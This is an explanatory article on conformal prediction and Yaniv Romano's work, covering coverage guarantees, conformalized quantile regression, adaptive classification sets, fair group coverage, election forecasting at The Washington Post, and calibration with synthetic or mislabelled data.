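# Yaniv Romano on conformal prediction and reliable uncertainty for machine learning

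## What a coverage guarantee is and how conformal prediction provides one

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error bounds on the output of a predictive model. It turns the model's single answer into a prediction set, which is a set of labels or a range of numbers constructed to contain the true answer at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any black-box model. It is also distribution-free, meaning it stays valid whatever probability distribution the data come from. Yaniv Romano, an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Technion in Israel, co-invented two of its standard variants.

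Romano illustrated the problem in *Statistics-Powered Safe ML*, a talk at the Technion in May 2025. In his example, a model classifies a medical scan, and the possible diagnoses include normal, concussion and cancer. His slide shows the prediction "normal" beside the question a doctor would ask, "Can I trust this?" The doctor can't tell from the label alone. Conformal prediction instead returns the set {normal, concussion}, along with a figure for how often such sets contain the right diagnosis, so the doctor knows that concussion still needs ruling out.

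Romano came to this work from image processing. He finished a doctorate at the Technion in 2017 under Michael Elad, where he studied image reconstruction among other subjects, and then went to Stanford as a postdoc with the statistician Emmanuel Candès. There he, Candès and Evan Patterson wrote *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), the paper he became known for in the field. He then returned to the Technion as a faculty member.

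The method is about twenty years older than that paper. In *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, Vovk (2025) traces it to conversations in the summer of 1996 with Alex Gammerman, who was building a machine-learning group at Royal Holloway, University of London, and Vladimir Vapnik, who was writing a book on support vector machines, a type of classifier. Vovk had thought the assumption that data are independent draws from one source was too narrow. Vapnik relied on it so habitually that he often left it unstated, and Vovk came to see it as the most basic assumption in machine learning. Gammerman presented a primitive version of the method in a lecture in December 1997, and Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders published the general method in 1999. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues added the "split" version, which needs less computation and is now the most common.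 The standard book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, appeared in 2005, with a second edition in 2022.

### Coverage, accuracy and confidence

Coverage is how often prediction sets contain the true answer. Write X for the input (the scan), Y for the true answer and C(X) for the prediction set. A coverage guarantee at level 1 − α is the inequality

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

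where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. With α = 0.1 the target is 90%.

Coverage differs from accuracy, which is how often the model's single best guess is right. Users can't choose a model's accuracy, but they can choose 90% coverage even for a weak model, because it can reach that level by returning larger sets. A procedure that ignores the scan and lists every possible diagnosis nine times out of ten, and none the tenth time, has exactly 90% coverage but is worthless. Coverage therefore means little unless one also knows how large the sets are.

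Coverage also differs from a model's own confidence scores. A neural-network classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which outputs a positive number for each label. The numbers add up to one, and people read them as probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that nothing ensures these numbers are any good, since the network may have overfitted its training data. Models that output a range have the same problem. Romano and colleagues cite earlier experiments with networks trained to give 95% intervals, where actual coverage ranged from 95% to well below 50% depending on how the networks were tuned. Conformal prediction still uses such numbers, but first checks them against fresh data.

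### Split conformal prediction

The original version of conformal prediction refits the model for every candidate answer, and a numerical answer has infinitely many candidates. The split version fits the model only once. Suppose a model predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure.

1. Divide the labelled examples into a training set and a calibration set of n examples. Fit the model f on the training set only.
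2. For each calibration example compute a conformity score, a number that grows as the model's output fits the true answer worse. The simplest is the absolute error, |Y − f(X)|.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. For a new patient with features X, output the interval from f(X) − q to f(X) + q.

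Other scores work the same way, except that step 4 becomes "keep every answer whose score would be at most q". For a classifier, the score can be one minus the softmax output of the true label. The prediction set then contains every label whose softmax output is at least 1 − q. With the absolute error, every patient gets an interval of the same width, 2q, however easy or hard the case. Romano's 2019 method addresses this weakness.

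The calibration examples have to stay out of training because a model adapts to the examples it learns from. Its errors on those examples are usually smaller than its errors on new patients, so a q computed from them would be too small.

Position k in step 3 corresponds to the quantile of the calibration scores at level (1 − α)(1 + 1/n). This is slightly higher than the plain 90% quantile, the value below which 90% of the scores fall, and the proof shows why.

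### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new case is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though they are not independent, since each card dealt changes what is left. Vovk reports that Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Gammerman showed there is little to gain from the stronger assumption of independent draws.

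The new patient also has a score, though nobody knows it yet because it depends on the true answer. The model was fixed before calibration began, so the same formula produces this score and the n calibration scores. If the patients are exchangeable, the scores are too. If we also assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1. The probability that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1).

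If the new score ranks k-th or lower among all n + 1, then at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, which is q. The reverse holds as well. And a score of at most q is exactly the condition for the interval to contain the true answer. Hence

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so the method does not achieve its guarantee by making the sets needlessly cautious. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model, but a bad model has large errors, which make q large and the intervals wide.

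With 19 calibration patients and α = 0.1, k = 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 6 mmHg, a patient for whom the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg gets the interval from 6 to 18 mmHg. The 19 errors divide the number line into 20 slots, and the new patient's error is equally likely to land in any of them. The interval covers the true drop when the error lands in one of the first 18 slots, so coverage is at least 18/20, or 90%.

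For 19 patients, the plain 90% quantile would have been the same error, since 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 also rounds up to 18. With 20 patients, the plain quantile is still the 18th error, and coverage falls to 18/21, about 86%. The corrected rule uses the 19th error, which gives coverage of 19/21, just over 90%.

With only 8 calibration patients, k = ⌈0.9 × 9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth error. Even setting q to the largest error would cover only 8 of the 9 slots, or 89%. By convention, the method sets q to infinity, so the interval is the whole number line (or, for a classifier, the set contains every label). A finite interval needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples: 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%.

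Nine patients are enough for the inequality to hold but too few to rely on, because the probability in it also averages over random draws of the calibration set. A hospital calibrates once and keeps using the resulting q. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, for independent draws without ties, the long-run coverage of one calibrated system follows exactly a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). For 19 patients, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and roughly one calibration set in twelve leaves true coverage below 80%. With 999 patients, the standard deviation is just under one point.

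### Coverage on average and coverage for each patient

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it applies to coverage averaged over all cases, not to any particular group or patient. A method that always covers the truth for 90% of patients and never for the other 10% has 90% marginal coverage. Split conformal prediction with absolute errors can come close to this. If one patient in ten belongs to a group whose errors are all larger than everyone else's, the 90% cut-off falls near the boundary between the two groups, so the intervals cover the other patients but miss nearly everyone in that group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with a doctor whose statements are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. In his talk, Romano lists the lack of a guarantee for particular groups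 or patients as one of the method's two limitations. The other is its reliance on calibration data that resemble the cases met in use.

A coverage guarantee is an average over cases, so its meaning depends partly on what counts as a case. In radiotherapy planning, a model may predict the dose in every voxel, or small cube, of a patient's body, and intervals could cover 90% of voxels overall even if the predictions for a few patients were very poor. Archambault (2026), in *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction...*, therefore computes one score per patient. When that score is the largest voxel error, the intervals contain the true dose in all of a new patient's voxels at once with at least the chosen probability, but they were wide. A score based on a quantile of the voxel errors gave narrower intervals, but its guarantee covers only a set share of each patient's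 voxels. On head-and-neck cases, both versions reached coverage in line with the target. A guarantee about patients is better for a clinician than one about voxels, though it is still an average over patients.

What the 22-year-old wants is conditional coverage, which holds for every value of the input:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

No method can provide this for all distributions and still give useful sets when the inputs are continuous. Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved versions of this result, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short argument for it.

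Suppose a method had conditional coverage for every distribution. Let x be an exact combination of features (age, weight, laboratory values to the last decimal) and y any outcome, even an absurd one such as a drop of 500 mmHg. Now suppose a second population is identical to the real one, except that with a tiny probability ε a patient has exactly the features x and the outcome y. Ordinary patients never match x to the last decimal, so everyone at x in this second population has the outcome y, and the method's interval at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α. But a sample of n patients includes one of these added patients with probability at most nε, so as ε shrinks towards zero, samples from the two populations become indistinguishable. The method's interval at x must therefore contain y with probability at least 1 − α in the real population too.

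Since y could be any value, the interval at x must contain each possible outcome with probability at least 1 − α. For a numerical answer, this makes the interval infinitely long with at least that probability. The method does no better than the worthless procedure that lists every diagnosis nine times out of ten. This happens for every distribution with continuous inputs, including smooth and well-behaved ones, because the guarantee must hold even if the distribution has spikes that no sample would reveal.

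Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to get it is to run the ordinary method at 99.5%. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of the population, fall in one such subgroup, they amount to at most 5% of it. The resulting intervals are very wide, and the paper proves that no distribution-free method can do essentially better. The guarantee is hard to achieve because it must hold for every such subgroup, including arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common. Groups named in advance are much easier. Calibrating separately within each one gives each its own guarantee, provided it has enough calibration examples, which again means at least nine for a finite interval at 90%.

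## Intervals and label sets that adapt to each case

No method can guarantee coverage for every individual patient, but some can give hard cases wider intervals than easy ones. Split conformal prediction with absolute errors gives every patient an interval of the same width, because it adds and subtracts the same q from each prediction. If a drug lowers blood pressure by a similar amount in most young patients but by very different amounts in old ones, the intervals will be too wide for the young and too narrow for the old. Romano's two best-known methods keep the marginal guarantee but change the conformity score so that harder cases get larger prediction sets. Conformalized quantile regression (2019) does this for numerical answers, and an adaptive classification method (2020) does it for labels.

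### Conformalized quantile regression

Ordinary regression estimates the average outcome for patients with given features. Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, estimates a chosen quantile of their outcomes instead. The range between the estimated 5% and 95% quantiles should contain 90% of outcomes, and it is wider where outcomes vary more.

Fitting a quantile only requires a different measure of error. Ordinary regression minimizes squared error, which penalizes guesses that are too high and too low equally. Quantile regression at level τ minimizes the pinball loss, which for a true value y and an estimate ŷ is

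τ(y − ŷ) if y > ŷ, and (1 − τ)(ŷ − y) otherwise.

At the 95% level, an estimate one unit too low has a loss of 0.95, and an estimate one unit too high has a loss of 0.05. Suppose 20% of outcomes lie above the current estimate. Raising it by a small amount δ reduces the loss by 0.95δ for that 20% and increases it by 0.05δ for the other 80%. Averaged over all outcomes, the reduction is 0.19δ and the increase is 0.04δ. Raising the estimate keeps lowering the average loss until only 5% of outcomes lie above it, where the reduction and the increase are equal.

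Quantiles estimated from a finite sample can still be wrong, and quantile regression alone has no guarantee that 90% of new outcomes will fall in the range. Romano and colleagues therefore treat the range as a first guess and calibrate it:

1. Fit the two quantile models, lower(x) and upper(x), on the training set.
2. For each calibration example, compute the conformity score max(lower(X) − Y, Y − upper(X)).
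3. Take the same quantile of these scores as in split conformal prediction and call it Q.
4. For a new patient, output the interval from lower(x) − Q to upper(x) + Q.

The score is the distance from the true answer to the nearer end of the range, counted as positive when the answer falls outside the range and negative when it falls inside. With an estimated range of [10, 14] mmHg, a true drop of 17 mmHg scores 3 and a true drop of 11 mmHg scores −1.

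Suppose the model estimates [10, 14] for one patient and [10, 30] for another, and calibration gives Q = 1.5. The intervals become [8.5, 15.5] and [8.5, 31.5]. Both grow by 3 mmHg, and the second patient's interval is still much wider. If the estimated ranges were too wide, so that well over 90% of calibration outcomes fell inside them, Q is negative and the intervals shrink. With Q = −1, they would be [11, 13] and [11, 29].

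The proof carries over from split conformal prediction, and Theorem 1 of the paper states the same two bounds, the upper one for scores without ties:

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Neither bound restricts which side the misses fall on. Every patient whom the interval misses could have responded less than predicted, which matters if a weak response is the dangerous one. A variant of the method controls each tail separately, but produces longer intervals. It corrects the lower end with a quantile of lower(X) − Y and the upper end with a separate quantile of Y − upper(X). The true answer then falls below the interval with probability at most α_lo and above it with probability at most α_hi. The user picks these two rates so that they add up to α.

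### How much shorter the intervals are

Locally weighted split conformal prediction is an earlier way to vary the width. It divides each error by an estimate of the typical error for similar cases, then multiplies q by the estimate for each new case. The estimate has to come from errors on the training set, which are usually smaller than errors on new cases. A neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, and the tiny errors left over are a poor guide to which cases are hard.

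Romano and colleagues first compared the three methods on simulated data with outliers and a spread that varied with the input. With a coverage target of 90%, the average interval length was 2.91 for split conformal prediction, 2.86 for the locally weighted version and 1.99 for conformalized quantile regression. All three covered between 91% and 92% of test cases.

They then used eleven public datasets, including data on medical spending, bicycle rentals, the strength of concrete and the number of comments on Facebook posts. They divided the outcomes in each dataset by their mean absolute value to make interval lengths comparable, and averaged the results over 20 random training-test splits.

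| Method | Length, random forests | Coverage | Length, neural networks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 2.24 | 90.0% | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Locally weighted | 1.82 | 90.0% | 1.81 | 90.0% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.41 | 90.3% | 1.40 | 90.1% |
| Quantile regression, uncorrected | 2.23 | 92.6% | 1.49 | 88.5% |

The new intervals were over a third shorter than the standard ones and almost a quarter shorter than the locally weighted ones. They outperformed both on ten of the eleven datasets. On the two Facebook datasets, the random-forest version covered more than it needed to, because many scores were tied and the upper bound in Theorem 1 no longer applied. Controlling each tail separately raised the average length from 1.40 to 1.58 with neural networks.

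Surprisingly, the corrected intervals were also shorter than the uncorrected ones, even though the uncorrected ones had more training data. One reason is that the score can be negative, so calibration can shrink an interval. The other is that Romano and colleagues used cross-validation to choose which quantile levels to estimate, which led to narrower ranges than 5% to 95%. This tuning can't break the guarantee because calibration makes up any shortfall.

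Danijel Kivaranovic, Kory Johnson and Hannes Leeb independently proposed a similar method in 2019. Their correction grows with the width of the estimated range instead of being the same for everyone, because they divide each score by the distance between the estimated median and the relevant end of the range. Romano suggested a simpler variant that divides by the full width. A correction of 10% would then extend [10, 14] by 0.4 at each end and [10, 30] by 2 at each end.

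The constant correction did better in practice, though it seems reasonable to give a wide range a larger one. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, tested all three methods with the best settings for each on twelve datasets, the earlier eleven plus house prices. The constant correction gave the narrowest intervals on every dataset, at about the same coverage. Its intervals were about 0.5% to 11% narrower than the rival method's, a difference often smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The rival method also produced some extremely wide intervals when the median estimate was close to one end of the range, because it then divides by a number near zero. Candès co-invented the winning method, though the code is public.

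Sesia and Candès also proved that if the quantile estimates converge to the true quantiles as the amount of data grows, then under mild conditions all three methods converge to the ideal interval, which has the right coverage for nearly every input. This doesn't contradict the impossibility of distribution-free conditional coverage, because the proof assumes that the quantile estimates converge.

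With finite data, the estimated ranges may be off by different amounts for different patients, and the single correction Q cannot fix this. Suppose the ranges are 5 mmHg too narrow at each end for smokers and correct for everyone else. If smokers are rare, Q stays near zero and their intervals miss the true value too often. If smokers are common, Q rises and everyone else's intervals become needlessly wide. If the quantile models ignore the patient's features entirely, they produce the same range for everyone, and the method again gives fixed-width intervals. Sesia and Candès found that intervals adapted poorly when the quantile models had too little training data, and they recommend using 70% to 90% of the examples for training and the rest for calibration.

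### Election night at The Washington Post

The Washington Post's live model for the US presidential election of November 2020 was the method's first real-world application, according to Stanford University's *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* (2021). Lenny Bronner, a data scientist at the Post, built it with John Cherian, a doctoral student in statistics at Stanford. The model estimated the votes that counties had yet to report. In Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020), Peter Wallsten, the Post's senior politics editor, said the purpose was to show readers how much uncertainty remained.

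The Post had already tried a different model in Virginia's 2019 state elections, which forecast turnout and assumed that its errors followed a normal distribution. Bronner, Johri and Bowers (2020), in *Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post*, report that when three quarters of precincts had reported, the model's intervals were meant to cover 95% of results but covered only 86% for the lower house and 81% for the state senate. They suspected that the order of reporting was the cause, because rural precincts tend to finish first and turnout was probably unusually high in the urban precincts that reported late.

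Conformalized quantile regression doesn't need to assume a normal distribution, but its guarantee still requires exchangeability, and counties that finish counting early aren't a random sample of all counties. Bronner and Cherian therefore assumed that demographically similar counties would move by similar amounts from their 2016 results. Their model calculated how far each finished county had moved. They ran it on every presidential election from 1992 on, and its predictions came close to the results.

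The Post's page showed each candidate's counted votes as a solid bar that faded into a gradient of likely final totals. The Post deliberately left out its average prediction because, Bronner told Stanford University, people who see an average tend to ignore the uncertainty around it. Joe Biden's gradient was short on the low side and long on the high side, because suburban counties that had finished counting suggested that he might do much better than the Democrats had in 2016 and was very unlikely to do worse. A method that puts the same margin on both sides of a single estimate could not have produced that shape. The model favoured Biden in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania for days before the counts ended, and he won all three. That is a good result for the forecast, but a few states in one election can't show whether the intervals had the intended coverage.

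The method also produces an interval for one county, while readers want state totals, and errors in neighbouring counties tend to go in the same direction. A 2021 version combined the county results using a Gaussian model that gave every pair of counties the same correlation, which brought back some of the distributional assumptions that conformal prediction avoids. The Washington Post still lists quantile regression and conformal prediction as the core of *elex-live-model*, its software package for later elections.

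For 2024 the Post replaced conformalized quantile regression but kept conformal prediction as one component of its model. Cherian, Bronner and Candès, in *Election modeling in 2024*, call the previous model unstable and note that the pattern of prediction errors changes from one election to the next. Their replacement averages two forecasts of each county's margin. The first comes from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small, fitted to counties that have finished counting, using their previous margin, racial composition and education. The second predicts how the last votes will shift the margin in counties that have nearly finished, a shift that depends on each state's counting rules. To get intervals for state totals, the model repeatedly resamples the data and refits itself (a bootstrap), and draws its county errors from a newer conformal method that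 targets coverage within specified groups of counties.

### Label sets for classification

A classifier's label sets can also miss the true label too often on hard cases. The older conformal method keeps every label whose estimated probability is above a single cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.30 and the estimated probabilities are correct. A clear scan with probabilities 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 gets one label, which is right 95% of the time. An ambiguous scan with probabilities 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 gets two labels, which include the true one only 75% of the time. Average coverage can still be 90% if most scans are clear.

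In *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) use a running total of label probabilities instead of a cut-off on each label's probability. For each calibration example, the method ranks the labels from most to least probable. In the simplest version, the score is the total probability of the labels ranked above the true one, so it is large when the classifier ranked the true label low. Calibration turns these scores into a threshold in the usual way. For a new case, the method adds labels to the set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches the threshold.

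With a threshold of 0.85, the clear scan gets one label because its top label has a probability of 0.95. The ambiguous scan gets three because the first two total only 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75, and the third brings the total to 0.90. Calibration sets the threshold, which need not equal 0.90 for a 90% target. If the classifier is overconfident, true labels rank lower than they should, and calibration raises the threshold to compensate.

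Both sets overshoot the threshold, one by 0.10 and the other by 0.05. The full method removes the overshoot by randomizing. It lays the labels end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its estimated probability, and the score is a random point within the true label's segment. If the estimated probabilities are correct, each label is the true one with probability equal to its segment's length, so the score is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. This holds for both clear and ambiguous scans, so one threshold can give both the same coverage.

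For the ambiguous scan, the third label raises the cumulative probability from 0.75 to 0.90. The threshold of 0.85 is two thirds of the way between them, so the method keeps the label with probability 2/3, and coverage is 0.75 + 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.85. For the clear scan, the method keeps the single label with probability 0.85/0.95, so the set is empty about one time in ten. This is hard to defend to a doctor, who could see no diagnosis for one of the easiest scans, or different sets for two identical scans. Always keeping the last label avoids both problems but makes the sets somewhat larger.

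Exact conditional coverage cannot be achieved, so Romano and colleagues tested how close the method came. They used one part of the test set to find the slice with the lowest coverage among those holding at least a tenth of the cases, then measured coverage on that slice in the rest of the test set. In simulations with ten classes, the older method's coverage fell well below 90% on such slices even when they gave it the true probabilities, so the problem was the score, not the classifier.

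On real data the gains were smaller and depended on the classifier. In one task, the classifier sorts mice into eight classes from 77 measurements. With a neural network and 500 examples for training and calibration, both methods reached about 90% coverage overall. On the worst slice, the new method covered 89% and the older one 83%. The sets that contained the true class held an average of 1.11 labels with the new method and 1.00 with the older one. With random forests, worst-slice coverage was 86% for the new method and 80% for the older one, and the sets that contained the true class averaged 1.54 and 1.22 labels.

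On handwritten digits, with a neural network and 10,000 examples, the newer method covered 90% of the worst slice, compared with 87% for the older method. With 500 examples the advantage disappeared, and the two methods covered 85% and 86%. With random forests, both methods fell short of 90% on the worst slice at every sample size, apparently because the forests estimated the probabilities poorly. Like conformalized quantile regression, the newer method needs a decent model to adapt well, but its marginal guarantee holds even with a poor one.

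Setting half the data aside for calibration hurts the classifier when data are scarce, so the paper also gives a cross-validation version. It trains several classifiers, each on all but one portion of the data, and scores each example with the classifier that wasn't trained on it. On the mice data, this version had better coverage on the worst slice, at 91%, and smaller sets, at 1.04 labels each on average. Its proven guarantee is weaker, at slightly below 1 − 2α, or about 80% for a 90% target, although coverage in the experiments stayed at 90% or above.

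### When there are many classes

Some sets in these experiments were too large to be useful. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they held about six to eight of the ten labels. The classifiers were weak because they used 50 summary numbers per image, and the large sets at least accurately reflected that weakness.

The main objection to the method is that it can produce very large sets when a good classifier has many classes. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels assigns a probability of 0.80 to the top label and spreads the remaining 0.20 evenly over the other 999, about 0.0002 each. To reach a threshold of 0.90, the method has to add 500 of these labels, for a set of 501. Nearly all of them are wrong, and their order is mostly noise, because a classifier can't estimate such small probabilities well.

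Angelopoulos and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with a regularized version, which adds a penalty to the score of every label below a certain rank. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 for each place below fifth and calibration with the penalty again gives a threshold of 0.90. The label in 14th place now scores about 0.80 + 0.09 = 0.89 and stays in the set, while the one in 15th place scores just over 0.90 and is excluded. The set has 14 labels instead of 501. The marginal guarantee still holds because calibration uses the same penalized scores, provided the user fixes the penalty beforehand or tunes it on separate data.

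Increasing the penalty reduces the adaptivity that motivated the method. Sets that would have been large shrink towards a common size, and they start to miss the true label when the classifier ranked it low.

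## Keeping the guarantee for small groups and with scarce, mislabelled or changing data

Romano's 2019 and 2020 methods guarantee coverage only on average over all patients. They also need a large enough calibration set with correct labels, drawn from the same source as the cases they are later used on. Much of his later work addresses what to do when one of these conditions fails.

### Equal coverage for each group

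Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed that prediction intervals should reach the target coverage in every protected group, such as each race or sex. They call this equalized coverage. With A for the group a person belongs to, the requirement is

P(Y ∈ C(X, A) | A = a) ≥ 1 − α for every group a.

The method calibrates conformalized quantile regression separately within each group. Suppose this gives a correction of 1 mmHg for men and 4 mmHg for women. An estimated range of [10, 14] then becomes [9, 15] for a man and [6, 18] for a woman. The usual proof and both of its bounds still apply because members of the same group are exchangeable, but n is now the number of calibration examples in that group.

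Only the calibration has to be done separately for each group. The model can still learn from everyone's data, which helps small groups that have too little data for a model of their own.

Romano and colleagues tested the method on a 2016 US survey of medical spending, with 9,640 non-white and 6,016 white respondents. Neural networks predicted how much each person used medical services, on a logarithmic scale. The target coverage was 90%, and the results are averages over 40 random splits of the data.

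| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Length, non-white | Length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, calibrated on everyone | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Split conformal, calibrated by group | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Conformalized quantile regression, calibrated on everyone | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Conformalized quantile regression, calibrated by group | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

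With split conformal prediction, calibrating by group closed a gap in coverage of five percentage points between the two groups. It made little difference to conformalized quantile regression, whose intervals already adapted to each person, but without group calibration the two groups were not guaranteed to have such similar coverage. Training a separate model for each group also gave valid coverage, but lengthened the white group's intervals from 3.10 to 3.20.

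The white group's intervals were still 23% longer than the non-white group's, which could also be considered unfair. Romano and colleagues reply that the difference shows how well the model predicts for each group. Hiding it would remove the incentive to collect more data or find better features for the group with longer intervals.

*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) argues that equal coverage across whole groups is too coarse a standard, and proposes equal coverage across groups among people with the same true outcome. Suppose intervals cover 90% of men and 90% of women, but among patients who barely respond to a drug, they cover 85% of the men and only 60% of the women. These intervals satisfy equalized coverage but not the proposed standard. The paper finds that intervals generally cannot meet both standards.

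Calibration by group also requires knowing each person's group, and the law sometimes forbids decision makers to use that information. Each group needs enough calibration data as well. Five age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 50 combinations, so 1,000 calibration patients leave an average of 20 for each. A finite interval at 95% coverage needs at least 19, and the rarer combinations will have fewer.

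### Adding synthetic data when real data are scarce

If a hospital has 15 labelled scans of a rare condition and wants 95% coverage, ordinary conformal prediction can only return every possible label. A generative model could produce a thousand more labelled scans, but they may look nothing like real ones, and calibrating on them as if they were real would lose the guarantee.

Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, a paper from Romano's group, found a way to use such data while limiting the damage they can do. With 15 real examples, 1,000 synthetic ones and a 95% target, it works as follows:

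1. Compute the conformity scores of all the examples. Take the 951st smallest synthetic score as the threshold, just as ordinary calibration on 1,000 examples would.
2. The new case and the 15 real examples make 16 real scores. For each rank from 1 to 16, find a window of synthetic scores in which a real score of that rank would probably fall if real and synthetic scores had the same distribution. For the highest rank, the window runs from roughly the 905th to the 987th synthetic score.
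3. For each candidate label, find the rank of its score among the real ones. Replace the score with the closest synthetic score in that rank's window that is no larger. If the score lies outside the window, use the nearer end of the window.
4. Keep the label if the replacement is at or below the threshold.

A parameter β controls the width of the windows. If the two distributions are the same, each window contains its real score with probability at least 1 − β. The experiments used β = 0.4.

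When a window lies entirely at or below the threshold, labels with that rank stay in the set whatever the synthetic data look like. When it lies entirely above, they are out. The synthetic data affect the outcome only for ranks whose window straddles the threshold. The new case is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks, where m is the number of real examples, so its coverage satisfies

L/(m + 1) ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ U/(m + 1).

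Here L is the number of ranks whose window ends at or below the threshold, and U is the number whose window starts at or below it. Both depend only on β, the target and the two sample sizes, so the user can compute them before seeing any data. With 15 real and 1,000 synthetic examples, coverage at a 95% target lies between 15/16 and 16/16, or 93.75% and 100%. At a 90% target it lies between 13/16 and 15/16, or 81.25% and 93.75%. Poor synthetic data can therefore reduce coverage to as much as 1.25 percentage points below the target in the first case and 8.75 in the second.

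The bounds require the real examples to be exchangeable with the new case and the synthetic scores to have no ties. They hold even if the user picks the synthetic data after looking at the real data, for instance by keeping only the images that most resemble real ones. Bashari and colleagues also prove that coverage is at least 1 − α − β − ε, where ε measures how much the real and synthetic scores differ. With β = 0.4 and a 95% target, this guarantees only 55% coverage even for perfect synthetic data, so only the rank-based bound is useful here.

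Together, the four steps use the cut-off from the synthetic data but keep it within limits set by the real scores. At a 90% target, the cut-off can't go below the 13th smallest real score or above the 15th. At 95%, it can't go below the largest real score and has no upper limit.

The main test used photographs from 30 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, and a classifier that had not trained on them. For each class, the researchers took 15 real images and generated 1,000 synthetic ones with Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "A photo of a golden retriever". They calibrated each class separately with a 95% target and repeated the experiment 100 times.

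With real images alone, every set contained all 30 labels. With synthetic images alone, coverage was 57% for Siberian huskies and under 1% for admirals, a type of butterfly, probably because the prompt can also mean a naval officer. The combined method covered 94.1% of the huskies with an average of 4.2 labels per set, and 93.6% of the admirals with 5.8. Across the 30 classes, coverage ranged from 93.6% to 99.4% and average set size from 2.9 to 7.4 labels.

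Most of the drop from 30 labels to about four comes from accepting 93.75% coverage instead of 95%, and that doesn't require synthetic data. With 15 examples, ordinary conformal prediction uses the largest real score as its cut-off at both a 93.75% target and a 90% target. The paper reports its results for the 90% target, where the sets for huskies held 4.0 labels and covered 94.1%, almost the same as the combined method achieved at 95%.

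The synthetic images had a larger effect at the 90% target. For cigarette lighters, whose generated images resembled the real ones, they reduced the average set from 5.4 labels to 3.9 and coverage from 94.2% to 89.6%, close to the target. For huskies, they reduced the average set from 4.0 labels to 2.4, but coverage fell to 80.4%. The user can choose β to raise the worst-case coverage, but with 15 real examples that coverage changes in steps of 1/16, so guaranteeing 95% still requires returning every label.

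A follow-up, *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025), extends the approach from prediction sets to other statistical procedures that control an error rate, including tests of one or many hypotheses. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) instead uses past tasks with both real and synthetic data to estimate how far synthetic results tend to be from real ones.

### Wrong labels

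Extra data help little if the real labels are wrong. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, a 2023 conference talk by Romano, Einbinder and colleagues, cites an analysis of ten popular datasets that found 3.4% of labels were wrong on average, and 6% in ImageNet.

If annotators make the same kinds of mistakes throughout, ordinary conformal prediction still guarantees coverage of the label that an annotator would have given, but a patient, for example, cares about the true diagnosis. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) shows that the guarantee extends to the true label when mistakes tend to make the scores larger. Formally, for every number t, a score computed with the noisy label must be no more likely to be at or below t than one computed with the true label. Larger scores raise the cut-off and enlarge the sets, so coverage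 of the true label can only go up.

This happens when mistakes make the labels more spread out. In classification, it happens if the noise makes the label probabilities more equal without changing their order, and the sets contain the most probable labels. In regression, it happens if measurement errors are symmetric around zero, outcomes for similar patients have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and the interval contains the median outcome.

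The researchers tried this on 10,000 small photographs that about 50 people had each labelled. They calibrated with one person's labels, about 5% of which disagreed with the majority. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the majority's choice about 93% of the time, compared with 90% when the researchers calibrated with the majority labels. In one example, the set for a photograph of a cat was {cat, dog} instead of {cat}.

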